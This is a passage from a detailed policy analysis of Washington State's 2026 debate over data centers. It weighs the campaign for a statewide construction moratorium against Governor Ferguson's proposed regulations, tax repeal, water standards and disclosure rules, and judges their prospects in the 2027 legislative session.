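The state's map multiplies pollution by vulnerability, which builds the same idea into the score as an assumption. The Washington State Department of Health says the map does not show how pollutants and social factors interact, and that agencies should not use it alone to identify overburdened communities.

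The study therefore gives the state a reason to look more closely at particular places, starting with Grant County, where 45 percent of residents are Hispanic. It does not show that data centers have made people in those places sicker or poorer.

### The campaign for a three-year halt

Before the city moratoria of 2026, the climate news outlet Heatmap wrote that Washington had "not exactly been a hotbed of opposition" to data centers. By November, more than 100 organizations wanted a complete pause.

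Several groups have organized parts of the campaign. Washington AI Resistance called a statewide day of action for October 4. In its notice, *MORATORIUM NOW*, the group demanded a moratorium and "real regulation of data centers and AI". People took part in communities across the state, according to Common Dreams' *'Halt the Out-of-Control Tech Oligarchs'* (2026). Later that month, the environmental group Columbia Riverkeeper asked its supporters to back a three-year moratorium (McNealy, *Take Action*, 2026).

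On November 11, KIRO 7 reported that Front and Centered planned to work with legislators on a moratorium bill for the 2027 session. Liz Emmens of Tri-Cities Data Center Watch, a local group in southeastern Washington, complained to the station about low-frequency noise that continues day and night.

Amazon's proposed data center campuses in the Tri-Cities and Walla Walla County gave Emmens's area a new reason to worry. Stiffler (2026) had reported on them a week earlier in *Amazon plans its first data centers in Washington state*. Residents wanted answers about electricity costs, water and effects on their neighborhoods, while Amazon pointed to jobs, tax revenue and its community investments.

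Washington AI Resistance, Food & Water Watch and three other groups sponsored a letter campaign aimed at Ferguson. Its Action Network page, *Governor Ferguson, Stand with Washington Communities against Big Tech*, showed 2,990 letters by early December. Seattle's councilmembers received more than 98,000 emails before their vote. Even if every sender wrote to all nine members, that would be almost 11,000 people in one city. The letter count may understate support for the statewide campaign, since the letter is only one of the campaign's actions.

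According to the letter, studies predict rolling blackouts within a few years. But the Northwest Power and Conservation Council estimated about a 13 percent chance of a shortage in 2029, even with very fast data center growth.

### What the moratorium would cover

Between July and November, the demand expanded from a moratorium on hyperscale data centers to one on what Sundberg describes as "all new data center construction". The broader moratorium would also stop a 20 MW project like Cle Elum's.

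A bill would need to specify whether "all" includes a hospital's server room or the expansion of an existing campus. Seattle and Spokane faced the same question. Exempting facilities below a megawatt threshold would protect most small users and better fit the July report, which focused on hyperscale development.

Neither KIRO 7 nor Sundberg reported any condition the state would have to meet before the moratorium ended. If it began in mid-2027, it would run until mid-2030. With a fixed end date, developers would know when they could build again, but the moratorium could end before the state had written any rules, or continue for two years after it had finished them. Legislators could instead end the moratorium when certain studies and rules were complete, with three years as the limit.

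They would also have to decide what to do about projects already seeking permits. Two large projects entered Seattle's permitting process just before the city's halt took effect, according to *Seattle's Historic Moratorium Didn't Stop This Data Center* (Krieg, 2026). A statewide bill would take months to pass, which would give developers much more warning.

Supporters also disagree about what the pause is for. Hearn wants time to understand the long-term effects of data centers. Washington AI Resistance's petition, *Washington State Needs a Data Center Moratorium!*, also objects to AI itself, citing lost jobs, social instability and the concentration of wealth. According to the Seattle Times opinion piece, Seattle councilmember Debora Juarez said she would stop AI and data center development entirely if she could.

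Studies of water or diesel exhaust would not resolve those objections, so legislators who support a temporary halt should expect some of their allies to ask for a permanent one when it expires.

### The case for a pause

Hearn's best-supported argument is that the state approves data centers "in this really piecemeal way". Cities and counties handle zoning, while separate state offices handle air, water and energy. Sabey's expansion in Quincy is a clear example. A moratorium wouldn't fix this by itself, but it would stop the state from approving more projects through a process that doesn't account for their combined effect.

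The argument that the effects are unstudied is also partly right. Washington still doesn't know how much water its data centers use, and it hasn't studied their combined effects statewide. The Department of Ecology told Inside Climate News that perhaps no industry had grown so quickly since airplane and automobile manufacturing, and that unchecked growth could have "serious consequences for communities". Agencies try to put protections in place before a new industry emerges, the department said, but advocates say those protections are missing.

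But the state doesn't need to stop construction to study data centers already running. It could require Quincy's operators to report their water use next month and still let others build. Missing information justifies a halt only if building in the meantime would do harm the state couldn't easily undo.

A pause is most useful for decisions about location and equipment, which are hard to undo later. Legislators can apply new electricity rates and reporting rules to existing data centers, as House Bill 2515 would have done. Replacing dozens of diesel generators or a cooling system is much more expensive, and nobody can move a finished campus away from a school.

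As a rough calculation, suppose a new data center would pay $5 million a year in property tax, a little less than the average for Grant County's ten largest taxpayers. Delaying it by three years would cost local governments $15 million. In the earlier example, a data center that closed after five years left other customers with $250 million in unpaid equipment costs. Since $15 million is 6 percent of $250 million, a pause that prevented that loss would be worth the lost tax if the chance of an early closure was above 6 percent.

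However, a contract with a full exit fee and enough collateral would prevent the same loss without delaying the tax revenue. The financial risk to other customers is therefore a stronger argument for such contracts than for a moratorium, unless the state can't get the contracts in place in time.

The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, argues for statewide halts because local ones can push projects into neighboring areas with weaker protections. A statewide halt in Washington could likewise push projects into Oregon, where they would draw on much of the same regional power supply.

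### Construction jobs

Building trades unions have the most immediate reason to worry about a halt. A workgroup document from the Washington State Department of Revenue (2025) listed 9,955 unemployed construction workers at the start of 2025, and a quarter of the unions had not yet reported. More than 1,700 of those workers were apprentices, who can't finish their training without job sites. In July 2025, about 1,000 electricians were working on data center projects in the state.

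Some of that work would continue during a moratorium. Electricians could finish projects that already had permits and keep refurbishing old data centers, unless the bill stopped that too. But the chance that new projects might resume in 2030 would be little comfort to an apprentice.

Critics reply that the jobs are temporary and often don't go to local people. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* says electricians and other highly paid workers often travel from project to project around the country. This argument is less convincing in Washington, where the tax exemption has required labor agreements on new projects since 2022 and many local workers are available.

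The institute makes a stronger point about jobs, citing a report by the utility Indiana Michigan Power that data centers create one-hundredth as many jobs per unit of power as other industries. If electricity is scarce, a megawatt that goes to a data center may not be available to a factory that would employ more people. This matters only where other employers want the power, but some probably will in a region expecting shortages.

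Unions differ on moratoria. The hospitality union Unite Here Local 8 and the Seattle Education Association, a teachers' union, signed a letter supporting Seattle's halt, according to Food & Water Watch's *25+ Groups Call on City Council To Pass Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Their members pay electric bills but don't build data centers, so signing put none of their jobs at risk.

### Rural taxes

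Data centers reportedly pay about 75 percent of Quincy's property taxes, according to MRSC, and Heatmap wrote that rural communities in eastern Washington have benefited enormously.

A ban on new construction would leave existing data centers on the tax rolls, so Quincy would keep most of its current tax revenue. Places that hope to follow Quincy, such as Walla Walla County, would give up more potential revenue. A company that planned to open in 2028 might wait two years or choose another state. The workgroup's findings, published by the Washington State Department of Revenue (2025), list permitting timelines and speed to market among the most important factors when developers choose a site, which supports the industry's warning that a long halt would drive some projects away for good.

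A power shortage already limits what some companies can build. PBS reported that Sabey's Quincy campus can draw no more than 70 MW and that one data hall will stay empty until the company finds more electricity. Sabey wants to add four more halls after that. In places like Quincy, the first year or two of a moratorium might cause very little economic loss, because the new buildings would have had no power.

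The tax revenue also complicates the environmental justice argument. Hispanic families in Quincy breathe the exhaust, but they also use the new hospital and high school. Homeowners benefit directly from the lower tax rate, while renters may not get any of the savings. Front and Centered's map shows data centers near vulnerable people but leaves out any benefits those people receive from them.

The Data Center Coalition did not respond when Inside Climate News asked about the study. On its website, the coalition calls data centers "vital economic engines for local communities". That fairly describes Quincy's finances, but it doesn't address the complaint that some residents bear more of the harm than others.

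### Moving projects to other states

A moratorium might increase greenhouse gas emissions if it sent data centers to states with dirtier electricity. Whatcom Watch's *Data Centers’ Climate Impacts in the Northwest*, which summarizes Moore's study, says that Washington's data centers have had a modest climate impact so far and that state law prevents many of the problems seen elsewhere.

The size of the benefit depends on which power a new data center would use in Washington. A 100 MW facility running on unspecified power would account for about 268,000 metric tons of emissions a year. If it moved to a state where a coal plant met the extra demand, at roughly one ton per megawatt-hour, it would account for about 613,000 tons. If a gas plant met the demand, the move would make little difference to emissions.

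Washington's advantage should grow after 2030, when utilities have to supply carbon-neutral electricity. A data center that opened in 2028 would operate under that rule for most of its life, so the argument is reasonable over the long run. But it assumes that utilities can find enough clean power for everyone. If they can't, each new data center makes the 2030 target harder to meet.

The argument also doesn't address the effects on people near the generators or on salmon. A data center campus in Ohio wouldn't affect the Columbia River, however dirty its power was.

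The Washington Policy Center, a free-market think tank in Seattle, makes a different argument about relocation in *A Data Center Moratorium Won't Solve the Problems Proponents Say It Will*. Kimball writes that AI development would continue without the United States and that a moratorium's only lasting effect would be to give China an advantage. Kimball was responding mainly to Sanders's proposal for a national halt, and the argument applies only weakly to a moratorium in Washington State alone.

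Kimball's stronger argument is that energy use will keep growing and the country will need more supply regardless of AI. A pause would slow the growth in demand for three years, but it wouldn't add power plants or transmission lines, so it would help only if utilities used the time to increase supply.

### Regulation without a halt

The strongest reply to the moratorium campaign is that the state could adopt most of the protections it wants while construction continues. The AI Now Institute itself lists many of them:

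- state review of every data center project of 20 MW or more
- monthly public reports on energy and water use
- a ban on nondisclosure agreements between developers and local governments
- separate electricity rates for very large customers
- mandatory power cuts during emergencies

The institute considers a moratorium the most powerful of its state measures, but the other measures on this list don't require one. State review would address Hearn's complaint about piecemeal permits more directly than a moratorium would, and local noise rules could help Emmens's neighbors. A law could also apply to existing data centers, which a moratorium on new construction would not affect.

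The weakness of this reply is that Washington has already tried to pass such rules, in House Bill 2515, and failed. Without new rules, companies can keep building under the old ones, so they lose nothing when a bill stalls. A moratorium would give them a strong reason to help legislators finish the rules, provided that finishing them ended the moratorium. A fixed three-year term would give them much less reason, because they could wait for it to expire.

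The same Legislature would also have to pass a moratorium. The House passed House Bill 2515 with one vote to spare, and the unions and local governments that opposed it would have more to lose from a complete halt. Legislators who thought the bill's contract terms went too far are unlikely to vote for a three-year ban on construction. The call for a moratorium could still help the regulations pass if it made them look moderate.

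## The governor's plan of November 30, 2026

Ferguson announced his plan at El Centro de la Raza, a community center in Seattle, at the launch of a rally called POWER over Data Centers. The Sierra Club, Washington Conservation Action, the NW Energy Coalition, Climate Solutions and Front and Centered sponsored the rally. Ferguson said he was confident of passing the country's most comprehensive data center regulations, according to the Washington Governor's Office.

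Front and Centered still wanted a moratorium along with stronger regulations, its political manager, Guillermo Rogel Jr., told Robinson. Ferguson, Doglio and Hunt proposed regulations but no moratorium.

Doglio and Hunt had not finished writing their bill by December 4, when Sundberg reported that the policies under discussion were similar to House Bill 2515. Doglio said the new bill would go further, especially on reporting and transparency (Santos, 2026, *Washington state targets data centers*). For now, House Bill 2515 is the best guide to what the governor's priorities might mean in practice.

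| Priority | Current law | House Bill 2515 | November plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity costs | The UTC or local boards set rates, with no special statewide rule for data centers | Separate terms for data centers of 20 MW or more, including ten-year contracts and exit fees | Developers pay for their power and don't raise existing customers' costs |
| Taxes | New data centers pay no sales tax on their first servers, electrical equipment or installation | Later versions added an exemption in Spokane County | The last exemption ends |
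| Water | General water rights and permit rules | Proof of an adequate supply, with no limit on use | "Stringent" standards, not yet defined |
| Clean energy | Carbon-neutral power by 2030 and fully clean power by 2045, which can come from existing plants | 80 percent from new clean plants in 2030, and all clean power by 2045 | Data centers contribute to the state's goals |
| Public reports | No regular statewide report on each data center's water and energy use | Detailed yearly reports from large data centers | Public disclosure of water and energy use |
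| Nondisclosure agreements | Public agencies can sign them, but public records law still applies | No rule | State and local agencies can't sign them |

The plan's clearest additions to House Bill 2515 are the ban on nondisclosure agreements, the water standards and the end of the tax exemption. Its goals for electricity and clean energy are so general that the bill would already have met most of them.

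### Paying for power

Under the plan's electricity priority, developers would have to pay for the power they use, and data centers "must not increase costs for existing ratepayers". The Legislature can put the first requirement into a contract or a rate, but the second is harder to guarantee because data centers can raise wholesale prices for utilities that don't serve them.

Suppose new data centers in one county raise the regional wholesale price by $2 per megawatt-hour. A utility in another county buys 1 million megawatt-hours a year on that market, so its costs rise by $2 million. If it spreads that cost evenly over the 4 million megawatt-hours it sells each year, a household using 11 megawatt-hours a year pays $5.50 more. The data centers may have paid their own utility in full, and the second utility has no contract under which to bill them.

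To keep the second promise, the state would need to ensure that supply grows with demand. House Bill 2515's requirement for new clean power plants would have helped. The Yakama Nation's proposal to secure enough power before construction begins would help more directly. Hunt seems to have had supply in mind too, since she spoke of "bringing investment to our state to strengthen our grid". Santos reported that the bill would make data centers pay for grid upgrades, but a company can pay for a substation without adding any power to the region.

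The phrase "existing ratepayers" also needs a definition. Data centers already operating in Quincy are existing ratepayers, but House Bill 2515 would eventually have moved the large ones to the new terms. If the 2027 bill does the same, some of them may pay more, so the promise can't apply to them.

### Ending the last exemption

Ferguson will propose the repeal in his budget for July 2027 through June 2029. His estimate of more than $25 million a year covers only the state's share.

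The announcement does not specify whether the repeal would apply to companies that already hold certificates. A company that got one in 2026 may not buy its servers until 2028. If the repeal covers only new certificates, that company would still pay no sales tax on those servers, and the state would collect less at first. If the repeal also covers existing certificates, companies may object that the state changed the terms after they had started building. The Legislature took the stricter approach in March, when it ended the exemption for refurbishments even for certificate holders.

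A full repeal would put Washington in a minority. Robinson counted about 38 to 40 states that offer data centers sales tax exemptions, property tax reductions or similar deals. Virginia's exemption costs an estimated $1.6 billion a year, and Georgia's was expected to cost state and local governments $2.5 billion in 2026. Washington's remaining exemption costs far less, mostly because the state has far fewer data centers under construction and already taxes replacement servers.

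Federal tax law would reduce the effect on companies. A 2025 law lets them deduct the full cost of servers in the first year, including any sales tax they paid. Without the exemption, a company would owe about $8.6 million in state and local sales tax on $100 million of servers. At the 21 percent federal corporate rate, deducting that tax would save a profitable company about $1.8 million. Its net cost from the sales tax would still be about $6.8 million, compared with nothing in Oregon, which has no sales tax.

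The repeal could also end labor standards that construction unions won in 2022. Builders of new data centers must sign labor agreements, pay prevailing wages and use apprentices, but only if the owner wants the tax exemption. The Senate committee's version of House Bill 2515 kept that link. Without the exemption, owners would have no tax reason to accept those requirements. The bill's separate labor clause would not replace those requirements, because it covered only a data center's own power system. Legislators who want to keep the labor standards will have to put them into the new regulations.

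The Senate version of the 2026 bill would have given a tax exemption to data centers in Spokane County that got a building permit between July 2026 and June 2029, had at least 100,000 square feet, and earned an environmental certification within three years of opening. Ferguson can't end the state's last tax break for data centers and also accept a new one for Spokane County. If the exemption won any votes in February, the sponsors will need to replace those votes.

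### Water standards

House Bill 2515 did not limit how much water a data center could use. A "stringent" standard presumably would, but legislators could write one in several quite different ways.

One is to limit water use effectiveness, the liters of water that a data center uses for each kilowatt-hour its computers consume. The Senate version of the 2026 bill would have required companies to report this ratio. For example, a data center that each year uses 100 million gallons of water (about 379 million liters) and 500,000 megawatt-hours for its computers has a ratio of 0.76. To meet a limit of 0.5, it would have to cut its water use to 66 million gallons.

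The ratio is a fair way to compare data centers of different sizes, but it doesn't cap total water use. A data center twice as large could use 132 million gallons and still meet the same limit, even in a town with a shrinking aquifer. A cap on total use, or on use in the driest months, would protect the town better. It would also be harder to set statewide, since a limit that makes sense in Quincy may be needlessly strict near Puget Sound.

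Legislators would also have to choose which water to count. Microsoft's system in Quincy uses little drinking water but takes 260 million gallons a year from an irrigation canal. It would do very well under a standard that counts only drinking water, but much less well under one that counts all fresh water. Any strict limit on water use would push companies toward air cooling, which adds more to electricity demand on hot days.

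### Clean energy

Ferguson wants data centers to contribute to the state's clean energy goals, and Santos reported that the legislators' bill would make them meet "clean energy requirements". It is unclear from either description whether the power must come from new plants. That requirement was the main difference between House Bill 2515 and existing law.

The Senate version let companies get new clean power by generating it on site, buying it through their utility, or using an outside supplier if the utility agreed to deliver the power. If the utility refused, a company with a willing supplier could still have had no way to comply.

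The governor's priorities do not address free pollution allowances, which House Bill 2515 would have ended for electricity sold to large data centers. Under current law, the Department of Ecology had until October 1, 2026, to set the schedule of free allowances for utilities from 2027 through 2030, so a law passed in 2027 would have to change that schedule partway through or wait until 2031. Utilities can sell free allowances at auction, but they must use the proceeds to benefit their customers, with low-income households first, according to the Washington State Legislature's *SB 6171 Senate Bill Report*. If the state gave utilities fewer allowances without making data centers pay the difference, those households could be worse off.

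### Nondisclosure agreements

A nondisclosure agreement is a contract to keep information secret. A data center developer often asks a utility or local government to sign one before revealing its name, the site it wants or how much power it needs. The developer usually wants to keep landowners from raising their prices and competitors from learning its plans. Both reasons are legitimate, but the agreement also means officials may spend months on a project before residents hear of it.

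City Light's agreements in Seattle are a documented example. The companies had asked for up to 369 MW before residents read about the five proposals in the newspaper. Publicity also hurt the developers, since the mayor was suggesting a moratorium within weeks.

These agreements have limited legal force in Washington. The state's Public Records Act lets anyone ask an agency for its documents, and courts have held that an agency can't exempt a document just by promising to keep it secret. But a resident has to know enough about a project to ask. The agency can also tell the company about the request, and the company can ask a judge to block the release.

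Ferguson's ban would remove the promise of secrecy but would not, by itself, require an agency to announce a project. Requiring utilities to publish every request above a certain size would reveal more, though developers would object, as they did to disclosing duplicate requests.

State law may also protect some of the same information, because its definition of "proprietary customer information" includes the amount of electricity a customer uses and the technical details of its service. If the new bill does not change that definition, utilities may still refuse to release a data center's electricity use even without a nondisclosure agreement. The separate requirement for companies to publish their own figures would avoid this problem.

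The ban would have a large gap if it covered only public agencies, as Robinson and Sundberg describe it. It would apply to public utility districts and city utilities, but private companies such as Puget Sound Energy and Avista could still sign the agreements it prohibits. Avista's talks with a data center company led to Spokane's moratorium, and the ban would not have required Avista to disclose them.

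### Public reports

Doglio has promised the most improvement in this area, although House Bill 2515 was already demanding. An early draft, the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2515* (2026), included a finding that the public had little information about data centers' resource use, but the next version dropped it.

The Senate committee later let owners report one total for a whole campus. That would have made it easier to see a company's overall effect on a town but harder to compare buildings. The report would not have shown, for example, that one old building used most of the water. The new bill could require a figure for each building.

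It could also require someone to check the numbers. The old bill would have sent the reports to state agencies but did not provide for an audit. More frequent reports would also help, since with a yearly report due in March, Quincy would learn about an August water shortage seven months late.

### What the sponsors haven't decided

The size threshold will determine how many projects the rules affect. Sundberg describes the bill as covering "large-load" data centers, a term with no fixed meaning. The 2026 threshold of 20 MW would cover Blue Fern's project in Cle Elum, but a 75 MW threshold would exclude it and could also exclude some of the five Seattle proposals, which averaged 74 MW.

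*WA Gov. Ferguson pushes to end data center tax break* (Sarles, 2026) reported that the plan included new regulations for existing data centers, which could mean anything from yearly reports to new electricity contracts. House Bill 2515 would usually have let a data center keep its existing contract until it expired. If the new bill has the same rule, a company that signs a ten-year contract in early 2027 could keep its terms until 2037, unless its utility found that it wasn't recovering its own costs. That possibility gives companies a reason to sign before the law takes effect.

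The other dates in the old bill would also have to move. If each moved by a year, utilities would propose their terms by October 2027, and their boards or the UTC would approve them by August 2028. Zach Baker warned in Government Technology (2026) that rules would be harder to impose on finished data centers, and his warning applies to this delay too.

Robinson and Sundberg's list of Ferguson's priorities includes neither emergency power cuts nor diesel generators. The industry fought hardest over emergency cuts in 2026. "Data centers cannot turn off," Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told Axios (*Washington state lawmakers take on data center costs*, 2026). The Senate committee's main text still defined an "energy emergency" but no longer contained the rule that used the definition.

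Leaving out emergency cuts might win some votes, but it would give utilities fewer choices in a shortage and would not limit the diesel exhaust data centers release when the grid fails on its own.

The sponsors also need to decide how to enforce the clean power targets. The Senate version made data center owners solely responsible for meeting them and let the Department of Commerce write enforcement rules, but it set no fine. One model is CETA, under which a utility that misses its clean power standard owes $100 for each megawatt-hour of fossil power, multiplied by a factor for the fuel. The factor for an efficient gas plant is 0.6, so the penalty is $60 per megawatt-hour. At that rate, a 100 MW data center that fell short by 10 percent of its yearly electricity use, or 61,320 megawatt-hours, would owe about $3.7 million. That is probably enough to influence which power a company buys, although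 a company that can't find clean power would have to pay the penalty.

### Would it be the most comprehensive law in the country?

Ferguson's claim is about a law that doesn't exist yet, so the fairest comparison starts with House Bill 2515. Oregon, Texas and Minnesota each passed a law in 2025 that covers some of the same issues.

| Law | Who is covered | Costs and contracts | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
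| Oregon's POWER Act | Data centers above 20 MW that investor-owned utilities serve | A separate rate class and ten-year contracts with minimum payments | No rule |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | New electricity customers of 75 MW or more, in any industry | A study fee of at least $100,000 and proof of financial commitment | No rule |
| Minnesota's data center law | Data centers of 100 MW or more, for its main energy rules | Rates that keep costs off other customers, plus a yearly fee of $2 million to $5 million | Early state review of projects that need more than 100 million gallons a year |
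| House Bill 2515 (failed) | Data centers of 20 MW or more, at every type of utility | Ten-year contracts, collateral and exit fees | Proof of supply and yearly reports |

House Bill 2515 would have covered smaller data centers than the Texas and Minnesota laws do. Its threshold was almost the same as Oregon's, but it would also have applied to public utility districts, where most of Washington's large data centers are. The 2027 version would cover more subjects than any of the three state laws, with water standards, a ban on nondisclosure agreements and no sales tax exemption. Minnesota's law, by contrast, extended its tax exemption for data center equipment.

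Much of this would not be new. Heatmap's *Washington Wants Data Centers to Bring Their Own Clean Energy* noted that the 2026 bill echoed the Oregon and Minnesota laws. Florida has since passed a law with minimum terms for large electricity customers and limits on water permits for large data centers, according to ION Analytics' *DWM Data Center Legislative Tracker* (2026). The law also confirms that local governments can use their planning powers to regulate large electricity customers.

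The Washington plan covers many subjects, but Texas law is stricter in some respects. Texas requires new large customers to cut their use of grid power in an emergency, which the Washington plan does not mention. Texas also makes developers disclose their backup generators and any similar requests for power elsewhere in the state. That information goes to utilities and the grid operator, so Washington's yearly public reports would be more useful to residents.

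Minnesota's yearly fee is close to the one Washington's House removed from its bill in February, under which a 100 MW data center would have paid roughly $3.1 million. Ferguson has not proposed restoring the Washington fee.

House Bill 2515 also let a utility omit a contract term if it explained why. If that exception survives, a public utility district could offer weaker terms than Oregon's law allows. The plan can therefore plausibly be called "most comprehensive" for the range of subjects it covers, but that range is little indication of how well it would protect people.

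Davis Wright Tremaine reported that legislators in more than 30 states had filed over 300 data center bills by February 2026, and other states will be in session at the same time as Washington. New York has already gone further than Washington in one respect by pausing permits for the largest data centers.

### Reactions

The WA Data Center Moratorium Coalition, which represents the more than 100 groups seeking a halt, called the governor's proposals "long overdue" but said they fell far short of its demands. Lauren Redfield, president of Washington AI Resistance, said leaders should pause development "rather than simply accepting the current bulldozing by big tech as inevitable". Ferguson did not promise to veto a moratorium, so supporters can still try to add one to the bill. McNealy had already addressed Columbia Riverkeeper's appeal to both the Legislature and the governor.

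The Data Center Coalition called data centers essential infrastructure and objected to losing the exemption. Khara Boender told Santos that the projects Washington hopes to attract provide work for "tens of thousands of skilled trades people". That number seems much too high for Washington alone, where about 1,000 electricians were working on data center projects in July 2025. Workers in other trades would have to outnumber the electricians many times over for the total to be that high.

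The coalition's statement focused on taxes. It had earlier complained that the regulations would make Washington an outlier and that they singled out an industry that already faced many rules. The first complaint has weakened as more states have passed similar laws, at least for electricity contracts. It still applies to a requirement for new clean power and to any water standard much stricter than other states'.

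Neither Microsoft nor Amazon seems to have taken a public position on the November plan in its first week. Microsoft had opposed House Bill 2515 at its last hearing, according to the Columbia Basin Herald (2026). Ferguson told Santos that companies were now taking part in the discussions. They may expect a law to pass and want to shape it, though they could still oppose the final text.

Senator Drew MacEwen, a Republican from Shelton, made the most detailed case against the repeal. He told a Seattle radio host that the state could find $25 million in many other ways "without shutting down another industry in this state", and that with this plan the state was telling businesses they were not welcome. MacEwen is right that the amount is small. Over two years it comes to $50 million, less than a tenth of one percent of the state's operating budget of about $80 billion. But the repeal would make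 new data centers pay the same sales tax that most other buyers of computers pay, which is much less severe than shutting the industry down.

MacEwen also demanded a special session on rising utility bills, which he said data centers had not caused. Most studies of past prices support him on that point, but they don't rule out an effect on future bills, and the governor's electricity rules are mostly about new data centers.

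Unions and utilities had not made prominent statements on the plan by early December, but their positions on earlier proposals suggest what they will ask for. Building trades unions want construction to continue and may try to keep the labor standards that the repeal would remove. Public utility districts will probably defend their right to set their own terms. Puget Sound Energy supported the aims of House Bill 2515 but worried about competition for clean power, and a rule that makes data centers find new supplies will revive that concern.

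### Prospects in the 2027 session

The sponsors have very few votes to spare. The House passed the last bill 51 to 41, with six Democrats against it and no Republicans in favor, according to GeekWire. Democrats held 59 of the 98 seats, so two of them and four Republicans must have been absent. A bill needs 50 votes, so if the same members voted again, two supporters who refused to accept regulations without a moratorium could defeat it, unless the sponsors won over an opponent or an absent member.

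Representative April Berg, a Democrat from Mill Creek, may be one of the easier opponents to win over. She voted against House Bill 2515 in committee. *Meet the progressive Democrat bucking data center moratoriums* (Skibell, 2026) reports that in July she urged other legislators to write smart regulations instead of bans. Her position makes a moratorium harder to pass but leaves room for a bill with terms she likes. In 2026 Berg also led the House Finance Committee, which normally considers tax bills such as the repeal.

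The Legislature will not have exactly the same members. All House seats and about half of Senate seats were on the ballot in November 2026. Shewmake, who sponsored the Senate bill, did not run again, so Hunt will have to find the support that was missing in the Ways and Means Committee.

Santos reported that dozens of communities nationwide approved limits on data centers in the November elections, and that voters elected many candidates who wanted to slow the industry's growth. Ferguson cited public opinion as a reason for confidence. "It's getting done this year," he said. The national results may well put pressure on Washington's legislators, but they don't show that any senator who opposed House Bill 2515 has changed sides.

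The tax repeal is probably easier to pass than the regulations. Bills needed to carry out the budget are normally exempt from the legislature's deadlines, and legislators writing a budget have a reason to include the revenue from the repeal. The regulations would have to get through the same sequence of committees that stopped House Bill 2515. The state could therefore end the tax exemption in 2027 without adopting any of the rules that Ferguson announced with the repeal.

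State law requires the governor to publish his budget proposal by December 20, 2026. Legislators can start filing bills on December 7, so the text of Doglio and Hunt's bill could appear before the session opens on January 11. The session can last until April 25, 2027, and most new laws take effect 90 days after it ends. That would be late July, weeks after the one-year moratoria in Seattle and Spokane expire.
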